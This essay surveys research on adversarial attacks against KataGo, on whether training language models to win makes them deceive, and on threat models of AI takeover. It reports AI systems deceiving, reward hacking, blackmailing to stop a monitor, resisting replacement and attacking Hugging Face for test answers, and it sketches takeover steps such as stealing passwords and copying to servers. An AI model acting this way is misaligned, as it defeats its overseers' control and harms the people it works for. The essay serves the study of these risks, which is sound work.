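- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
- **A different network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly.

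The practice positions and repeated rounds both stopped the original attack. New attacks beat all three defences.

| Defence | Attack | Search tries per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | New ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
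| Practice positions, May 2024 | New ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | New ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds | New ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The original attack's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.)

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to set up a recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks in the table are all versions of the ring attack.

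The defences did increase the computing that attacks needed. The original adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The ring attack that beat the May 2024 version took about 3,700, and the one that won 42% of games after the repeated rounds took about 7,300. Attacks that used less computing became much less effective when the defender searched further. One won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 tries, but only 4% with 4,096.

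Over the nine rounds, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore work. But the repeated rounds seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, since the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one.

The attack on the different network is the weakest evidence that attacks take little compute, because the program had little training and its attacker used over four times as much. But it shows that the flaw isn't limited to KataGo's kind of network. Another group combined the two kinds in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable.

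A person who can beat one version of the ring attack can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo seems to have had to learn each version separately, even after playing thousands of games against earlier ones. This is a problem for Gillen and Barnett's idea that a system must have flexible rather than stored competence if it keeps beating good opponents. KataGo beats the best players in the world, but its competence against the ring attack looks stored.

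### Results from 2025 and 2026

Research outside Go has had mixed results. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that training against adversaries made programs more robust in a small game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence called PATROL in a small StarCraft battle. PATROL worked with one attacker and one victim if the defender knew what to expect, but it failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

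In July 2026, after months of studying KataGo, the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start worth about 18.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that head start. Before the match he had called winning without one "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

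Shin changed his approach after losing the first game. He opened the second with a long, well-known sequence that settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer ways to surprise him. He won the third by concentrating on territory. Studying KataGo and playing good Go against it helped him, but Pelrine's trick had given a much weaker player a far bigger advantage.

A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who had lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that messy moves wear the program down, and that this can work even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. His method sounds like the ring attack, but the report doesn't describe any match in which he tested it.

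### What this says about people who resist

Sceptics can argue that victories over people who play normally are weak evidence of how a system would fare in a conflict with people who are free to look for flaws. Nearly all the people who lost to AlphaStar, Libratus and OpenAI Five were trying to play the game well, whereas Pelrine was trying to break the program, and he succeeded. Wu partly agrees. He told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

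The attackers had unusual advantages, though. They could query KataGo's network about any position and play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search, and losing all those games had no consequence beyond the computing used. People had been free to probe KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before their programs did.

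Keeping a system secret would make this kind of search harder, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the system. People have used the ring attack to beat FineArt, a Go program whose code isn't public, after learning it from games against KataGo. Someone could likewise practise on an open model and then try what they found on a closed one with similar training.

A system that learned during the contest might also be harder to beat. KataGo's network stayed fixed however often it lost the same way, whereas Libratus spent each night fixing weaknesses its opponents had found. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. A language model agent can keep notes on what has gone wrong, even if its developers have frozen its network. But a system can notice a pattern without knowing how to respond. KataGo had extra training on the ring attack and still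 lost to new versions of it, and the model that learned to hide its role in party games gained nothing from that practice against an unfamiliar opponent.

People have exploitable habits too. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how Shin struggled with an unfamiliar move in the first game and then lost a lead that had given him a 99% chance of winning. Any one person's weaknesses are harder to find than KataGo's, because no one can freeze a copy of Shin and play it a million times, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. But people share many weaknesses, such as missing false claims in a fluent argument, so a system could learn about them from one group and exploit them in another.

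## Does training to win make a model more willing to deceive or cheat?

A system can learn which false claims people tend to miss and still not make them. Whether it makes them depends on its willingness to deceive, which training can change separately from its skill.

A model can gain skill without any sign that it has become more willing to deceive or cheat. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes models that practised hidden-role games with rewards for specific social skills. They got better at working out other players' roles and learned to steer their decisions. A model that does this when a game calls for it may never try it anywhere else.

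A model's willingness to deceive can also change while its skill at deceiving stays the same. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a choice of four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't have to share it, and any agent that entered the fourth lost a point. Only one agent knew which room carried the penalty, and nobody told it to deceive the others. The researchers cut one open model's deception to zero by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. They didn't change its weights, so it could presumably deceive as well as before once they stopped.

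They also tested eight leading models without adjustment. The models deceived the other agents in 73% of runs overall, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three others. The definition of deception is broad and includes keeping quiet, which many people would consider fair play in a game. But in 90% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 went further and proposed the bad room to another agent. Since Casey and colleagues tested finished models, their results don't show where the tendency came from. To learn what training to win does, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training.

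### How a reward for winning can reward lying

Suppose a model writes sales pitches, and 2% of them contain a false claim that nobody asked for. Its developers have it write two pitches for each product, ask customers which they prefer, and train the model to imitate the winners. The share of winners that contain a false claim is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w,

where p is the share of all pitches that contain one, and w is how often such a pitch beats an honest one. The p² covers pairs in which both pitches contain a false claim, so one of them has to win.

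If w is 0.6, false claims appear in 2.4% of the winning pitches. A model that copied the winners exactly would, after ten rounds of this training, make false claims in about 11% of its pitches, even though nobody meant to reward lying. If w is 0.5, the share stays at 2%, and if customers catch enough false claims to push w below 0.5, the share falls. The same training can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on whether lies help it win.

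Whether training to win makes a model more willing to deceive depends heavily on what the judges can see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for task success drove deception to nearly 100% on three tasks. The paper's explanation is that human raters rarely inspect everything an agent has done, so the agent can earn a higher rating through actions they never see. A training method designed to address this problem brought deception close to zero on the same tasks.

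### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models compete for approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news.

The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the more popular message and the reasoning behind it. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages.

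The instructions required the sales model to stay true to the product description, the campaign model to the candidate's biography, and the social media model to the facts. GPT-4o then checked the sales messages for unfair or deceptive practices, and the election and social media messages for figures that weren't in the source material, which El and Zou call disinformation.

The table gives the results for the second version of the training.

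| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with a problem, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The abstract gives different pairs of figures for sales and elections because it combines gains and harms from different models or training methods.)

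Problems became more common in five of the six rows. After training, one model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common, though neither has to involve a falsehood.

The percentage increases El and Zou report sound more dramatic than the counts. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose 14%, from about 23 to 27. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures, so winning doesn't always require more deception.

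The results also depend on the simulated audience. Its members had short biographies, many based on film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age and income, deceptive sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation didn't rise. The simulated customers also never receive the watch case, so they can't find out what it is made of. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims.

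The automated judging is crude too. A check for new figures misses false claims that contain no numbers, and it flags true figures that come from the model's training data. People mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgments, but they checked only 20 examples for each kind of problem.

El and Zou tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, but not that false claims caused it. People may have preferred the trained pitches because they were livelier, and the false claims may have been a side effect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system whose output misleads people from one that selects the output because it will mislead them. The word "silicone" is misleading in both cases, but only the second kind of system would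 be likely to search for new ways to mislead.

There was no comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from rewarding winners and how much from further training of any kind.

### When bad behaviour spreads beyond its training

El and Zou looked for misconduct in the tasks their models had trained on. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, from 2025. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

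In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues investigated whether dishonesty spreads this way. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on correct medical advice and another on seriously wrong advice. They gave both copies and the original model a test that compares a model's beliefs with its reasoning and its final answers. The original model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases, the copy trained on correct advice in 22.2%, and the copy trained on wrong advice in 34.5%. Part of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the correct advice making the model more honest.

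The pattern was less consistent for other training data. A model trained on subtly insecure code was deceptive in 31.6% of cases, but one trained on severely insecure code was deceptive in 26.8%, almost the same as the original model.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour spreads less to questions that are less like the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the amount of misbehaviour averaged −0.73.

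The models in these experiments learned by imitating bad examples. To connect emergent misalignment with training to win, researchers need a case where training rewarded the bad behaviour.

### What changes when the behaviour is allowed

*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests can make the program exit before the tests run.

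In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still hacked but showed much less of this wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises these results.

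A likely explanation is that the prompt changes what the behaviour implies about the model. An untrustworthy assistant would cheat on a test that the user wants solved properly, so training that reinforces such cheating may also make the model less trustworthy in other ways. If the user has allowed the shortcut, taking it is compatible with being helpful and honest.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. In one follow-up check, the model could use blackmail to stop a system that monitored it from being introduced. In another, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that had learned to hack misbehaved more than those that hadn't. Models whose training prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same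 as models that had never learned to hack.

This matters for approved contests because poker allows bluffing and Diplomacy allows lying. If permission works as well for bluffing as for reward hacking, developers could train a model to mislead its opponents in a game without making it less honest elsewhere. But nobody tested bluffing in these experiments, and there are three reasons for caution.

Inoculation prompting doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and others at the UK's AI Security Institute tried it and found no measurable benefit on their models.

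The permission may also need to be in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny trained another set of models on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models approved of reward hacking when asked, but after learning to hack, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without being trained on the documents. Teaching a model that bluffing is generally fine in games might therefore be a poor substitute for saying so in the training prompt for each game.

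Third, the misbehaviour can return when a situation resembles the training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt with instructions to do this and to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". When they put the same prompt in front of unrelated questions, the model still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 12% of the time. The rate was about 22% when they trained GPT-4.1 on another model's wrong answers instead of its own. Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to contests.

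In the 12% case, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning didn't bring the misbehaviour back. But in another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions mentioned preparing materials for a class.

### Does permitted bluffing stay in the game?

People who expect a model to deceive only where deception is permitted can point to poker players, who bluff without becoming less honest with their families. The results on inoculation prompting suggest that language models can make a similar distinction. After practising hidden-role games, the model told customers fewer outright falsehoods but concealed more.

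The opposing view is that repeated rewards for winning weaken the boundary. If training rewards only the result, a model that sometimes wins by breaking the rules will learn to break them more often. Most of the models in *Moloch's Bargain* became less truthful despite clear instructions to be truthful. Some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers, even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

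Deception learned from training to win may also be hard to remove. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others in which standard safety training failed to remove deception that the researchers had trained into a model. Training against examples of the deception taught the model to hide it better. The researchers had tried to make the deception last, though, so a habit picked up by winning games might be easier to remove.

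Which view is right probably depends on how well the contest enforces its rules. A poker program can't look at its opponent's cards because the software hides them. It can deceive only by bluffing, which the rules allow, so training never rewards cheating. In a negotiation, a developer might allow a model to hide its price limit but forbid it to invent market prices. If invented prices get better deals and nobody checks them, training rewards the model for breaking the rule, even though it was allowed to hide its limit.

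The developer could avoid rewarding disobedience by permitting every kind of lie. But the model would then practise lying in negotiations a lot, and real negotiations look very much like simulated ones. Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour fades as situations become less like the training data is therefore less reassuring for contests than for code. A person trying to stop a model from reaching a goal may also resemble its training opponents more than an ordinary user does.

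### How an experiment could settle it

Researchers could train copies of one model on identical games against the same opponents, and vary only the instructions and the reward:

1. The instructions say that players may mislead one another, and the winner gets the reward.
2. The instructions don't mention misleading anyone, and the winner gets the reward.
3. The instructions forbid misleading anyone, but the winner gets the reward even after breaking this rule.
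4. The instructions say that players may mislead one another, and a coin toss decides who gets the reward.

Comparing the first three copies would show the effect of permission. Comparing the first with the fourth would separate the effect of rewarding wins from the effect of just playing a game that allows deception.

The researchers would then need to test every copy outside the games, both in ordinary work and in tasks that look like contests but require honesty, such as bargaining for a client who has forbidden lying. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that testing only ordinary work could miss the problem. Separately asking each copy to deceive as well as it can would show whether its skill at deception had also changed.

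A model can mislead people by leaving things out, so counting false statements would miss some deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures of deception with human ratings. The number of false statements had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with 0.79 for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth.

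Each copy would also need several training runs, since Jose and Stastny's scores varied a good deal between runs of the same training.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares games with and without permission to lie. The agents built up industry and armies while sharing a limited natural resource, and could announce attacks that they didn't intend to make. They lied even without permission. When lying was permitted, they lied more often, mainly by bluffing and creating diversions rather than by directly betraying others. But the researchers changed only the agents' instructions and didn't train them, so the experiment can't show whether a model that learns to win by permitted lying becomes more willing to lie when it isn't allowed to.

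## Would winning approved contests be enough to overcome people opposing a harmful goal?

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers and, because of a flaw in its training, resists any attempt to replace it. The directors decide to replace it. The agent has practised thousands of negotiations and could out-bargain any director, but they don't have to bargain with it. They can require two signatures on every payment, ask the bank to freeze the account, have another AI system read the agent's logs, and cancel its passwords. If the agent gets round them once by hiding money in an outside account, they will check for outside accounts from then on.

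Contests rule out most of these moves. A losing poker player can't change what the cards are worth, and a StarCraft player can't call in a second army from another match. The loser of a game can also start again on equal terms, which an agent that the directors catch stealing probably can't do.

The agent doesn't have to follow rules either, and it may be able to choose when the conflict starts. Unlike a Go player, who knows that a game is under way, the directors may not learn that they have an opponent until the money is gone. Contest results can therefore understate a system's chances against people as well as overstate them.

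### Abilities that contests train, and abilities that they don't

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "cognitive superpowers" that could let an AI system far smarter than people overpower them. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman discuss six of these superpowers in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Approved contests give direct practice at about half of the six.

| Ability on Bostrom's list | Closest approved contest |
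|---|---|
| Strategising (long plans for distant goals) | StarCraft and Diplomacy, on a much smaller scale |
| Social manipulation | Diplomacy, negotiation and litigation |
| Hacking | Penetration testing |
| Technology research | None |
| Economic productivity | None, apart from the bargaining involved |
| Improving AI systems | None |

A system that invented a decisive weapon might not need to outwit anyone, so the abilities in the bottom half of the table could be enough to overcome opposition without skill at contests.

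Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat people without any superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his site Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and asks how many copies its owner could run. Using a forecast of Cotra's for about 2036, he supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

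10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

People could try to unplug the AI copies. Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for this by using threats or honest offers to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. Most copies would meanwhile behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are sure to fail. He credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with examining such scenarios in more detail.

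This argument relies on the number of copies, their ordinary human skill and their willingness to work together. Training on contests doesn't create more copies, although it might make each one better at recruiting allies or hiding its intentions. Copies also share weaknesses, so someone who found a trick like the one that beats KataGo could use it on all 300 million. The same trick would be unlikely to work on that many people.

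*Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives more weight to skill at dealing with opponents. It recommends watching for *strategically superhuman* agents, meaning agents that are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategy. The skills involved include predicting and persuading people, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while adjusting to events. An agent doesn't need every human ability, since it can pay someone to do what it can't. The essay warns particularly about attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents. All three jobs involve overcoming opponents, so training on contests would matter most in this version of the worry.

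Whether an agent counts as strategically superhuman also depends on its situation. A brilliant strategist that runs on a laptop and has no money doesn't qualify, because it can't rival what the best groups of people do with their resources. The standard also rises whenever people get better tools, so no test of a model on its own could show that it is strategically superhuman. One commenter suggested that people could stay safe by using better tools to keep ahead. The reply was that this is possible in principle, but AI systems could use most of the same tools.

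### Does the real world reward clever plans?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, marketing and much of science, but they doubt that it will have a large advantage at long-term strategy. A complex weather model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away, neither can do much better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on many people who are hard to predict, so a plan made of many moves and countermoves would go wrong however clever the planner was.

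Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If running a company depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. They also point out that leaders who succeed at one company often fail at another, as Steve Jobs did when he left Apple for NeXT, another computer company. If strategic skill transfers poorly between two computer companies, it may not transfer well from StarCraft to a conflict with a government.

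The Swedish scores are weak evidence that greater reasoning ability would be useless to an executive, because companies may choose executives for their experience or connections. Barak and Edelman reply that companies paying such high salaries would hire cleverer people if it helped. But even the cleverest executive available can't read every email in the company or work as a thousand copies at once.

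A commenter on their essay objected, correctly, that an AI system needs only one plan that works. But in an unpredictable world, the system can't be sure a plan will work until it tries it, and people may not give it a second chance if the plan fails.

Unpredictability is also a bigger problem for systems that follow fixed plans than for systems that adapt. An agent that reconsiders after seeing the result of each move doesn't have to foresee what will happen twenty moves later. Contests are good practice for adapting in this way. Cicero, for example, reconsidered its plans after every message. The people trying to stop a system also can't predict the future.

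### Will people have AI on their side?

Barak and Edelman think the relevant rival to an AI system is a group of people with AI systems of their own. They compare a company run by an AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Because both companies have excellent engineers, Barak and Edelman expect the AI executive to add little, if anything. People could also use AI to monitor other AI systems and to write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. They wouldn't need to match the AI's ability to find solutions, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it.

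Chess is an awkward example for this argument, according to a footnote in the essay itself. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer contributed anything.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) argues that games are a misleading guide to this question. It says machines dominate chess because people are slow, and that speed is irrelevant to most real work. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

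Later evidence suggests that speed matters more widely than they thought. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited how much the AI wrote and how fast. An agent that attacks a network within hours may likewise finish before a committee has met to discuss the attack.

But defenders can automate too. Programs that search for software flaws have been faster than people for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They expect stronger AI to help defenders in the same way, although Kapoor warned in May 2026 that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

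Persuasion may also help both sides. Import AI (2026) quotes Hackenburg and colleagues as saying that persuasive AI could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful or, if it became cheap, help small charities and grassroots activists.

All of this assumes that people's AI systems stay on their side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries won't protect people if the AI systems they all use are willing to cooperate against them. The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence for both views, since some of OpenAI's agents worked together on it while others refused to take part. Refusing is useful, but people would be safer if the systems that refused also reported the attack.

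### How much have longer tasks changed the argument?

Barak and Edelman also expect AI's advantage to lie in fairly short tasks that someone can grade, because those are easiest to train on. Suppose a beginner faces a task with twenty steps, has a 50% chance of reaching a dead end at each one, and gets a reward only for finishing. It will finish about once in

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A game program can make a million attempts, and its designers can restart it from any position. Nobody can restart a real election or run it a million times.

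When Barak and Edelman were writing, GPT-3 was a leading example of what AI could do. Systems can now work for much longer. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors were sceptical because the "single prompt" behind the project was thousands of lines long, agents in an earlier run had appeared to cheat, and Google hadn't released the code. They still considered the project part of the growing evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in to AISI's hardest simulated network, which took about 15 hours, is further evidence.

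So AI can now do some long tasks well, but these examples don't show that it can do them without frequent feedback. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, and an intruder can immediately see whether a password opens a server. A campaign manager, however, may wait years to learn whether a strategy was good. An agent that is good at long tasks with frequent feedback may still be bad at long tasks without it.

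This limit may not last. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* discusses a 2013 paper in which Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would do best where people can specify a problem and easily evaluate success. Epoch AI considers the prediction wrong because language models now do many tasks that nobody could have written rules for.

The limit also matters less if a system can take control without planning years ahead. Stealing passwords, copying itself to new servers and earning money all give quick feedback. A system might gain a lot of power by doing these well, one after another, even if it were no better than people at long-term strategy.

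### Two predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think what matters is how much power a system gets, meaning how far it can change the world around it. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at two things a strategist would need to do: forecasting events such as elections, especially compared with teams using simple tools, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

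The forecasting prediction is already in doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who say their AI forecasters make large profits, including one who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believes them, though he admits that luck could explain that result. Private reports of trading profits aren't strong evidence, since people who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

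Even a better forecaster may not be able to predict much further ahead. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also on Astral Codex Ten, explains that sports leagues work hard to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict. People in a conflict also have good reason to be unpredictable. For example, if a player bluffs the right amount in Kuhn's poker game, even an opponent who knows their whole strategy can't exploit it.

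The persuasion prediction has barely been tested. Kapoor and Narayanan had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The 2026 study in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers used a bonus of only £1. It shows that AI is persuasive, but not that it could persuade a bank employee to approve a transfer that would get them fired.

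Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that agents trained through reinforcement learning to pursue a single goal over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example is a boat-racing program that went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test were dangerous even though their goal was nearly as pointless.

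Kapoor and Narayanan's main reassurance is that organisations won't give a system important responsibilities until it has behaved well in less important ones. This works only if bad behaviour shows up early, and in Karnofsky's scenario the system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. People can also test a frozen copy as often as they like, which is how researchers found KataGo's weaknesses. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, in which case people might not learn much about what comes next from a long period of good results.

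### Twenty steps, with and without a second chance

Suppose that taking control of something important requires twenty steps, such as getting a password, copying files without setting off an alarm, and persuading someone to rent a server. People oppose every step, and the system wins each one 95% of the time. The chance that it wins all twenty is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose that it can try each step a second time if it fails, with the same chance of success. It loses a step only if it fails twice, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Its chance of completing all twenty steps is now

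0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

To do as well without a second try at each step, the system would have to win each step 99.75% of the time. That means cutting its failure rate twentyfold, from one in 20 attempts to one in 400.

Opponents who learn from the first attempt make the second one harder.

| Chance that a second try works | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| No second try | 95% | 36% |
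| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 95% |

These percentages are invented, and real steps aren't independent. One alarm can make people more watchful during every later step, and one stolen password may make several later steps easy. But the example shows why a high win rate in contests isn't enough to predict the result of a long conflict. It also suggests that people can protect themselves without being better than the system at any single step, as long as they notice its failed attempts and respond before it can try again.

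Rare errors are a serious problem for a system that must not fail. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that such errors will make AI unsuitable until at least 2029 for work that demands very high reliability. Secretly taking control from people who are watching would require such reliability. Running many copies may not solve the problem, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and one that gets caught could expose the rest.

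However, some failures have no consequences for an AI system. An agent that guesses a password wrongly on an unmonitored server can guess again, and a person who ignores a fraudulent email may never report it. A system that can keep trying in this way could succeed with ordinary skill.

### What contest training adds to a capable system

Suppose a general model would win each of the twenty steps 90% of the time, and contest training raises this to 95%. If the model gets no second tries, the training triples its chance of winning all twenty, from 12% to 36%. If it gets an independent second try at every step, the training raises that chance by only about a sixth, from 82% to 95%. Contest training therefore helps a system most when its opponents don't allow mistakes.

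It is uncertain whether practice would produce such a gain. General models already do well at several contests without special training. GPT-5.5, for example, bargained better than Hua and colleagues' small model, even after the small model had practised. The gains from practice also often depend on the opponent. The models that learned to hide their role in party games did no better against an unfamiliar rival. People opposing a harmful goal would be even less familiar, because they would be free to change the rules.

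Contest training could matter more if AI learns to do research before it learns to handle people. People could then use AI researchers to improve their defences before any system was able to take control. But *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that a system able to do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project could probably escape from realistic security measures. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* considers whether skill with people might lag because a system that improved itself very quickly through AI research would have to learn about people mostly from records, without dealing with them as it trained. The essay doubts that this would hold the system back for long.

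Practice against people would supply some of that missing experience. If developers trained their best research models to negotiate with, persuade and outmanoeuvre thousands of different people, that could shorten the time left to prepare. But a system that is already generally capable would probably gain less from training on today's contests than from further general progress. Its access to money and computers, and how quickly people noticed and responded to its failures, would probably matter more than its record at games.
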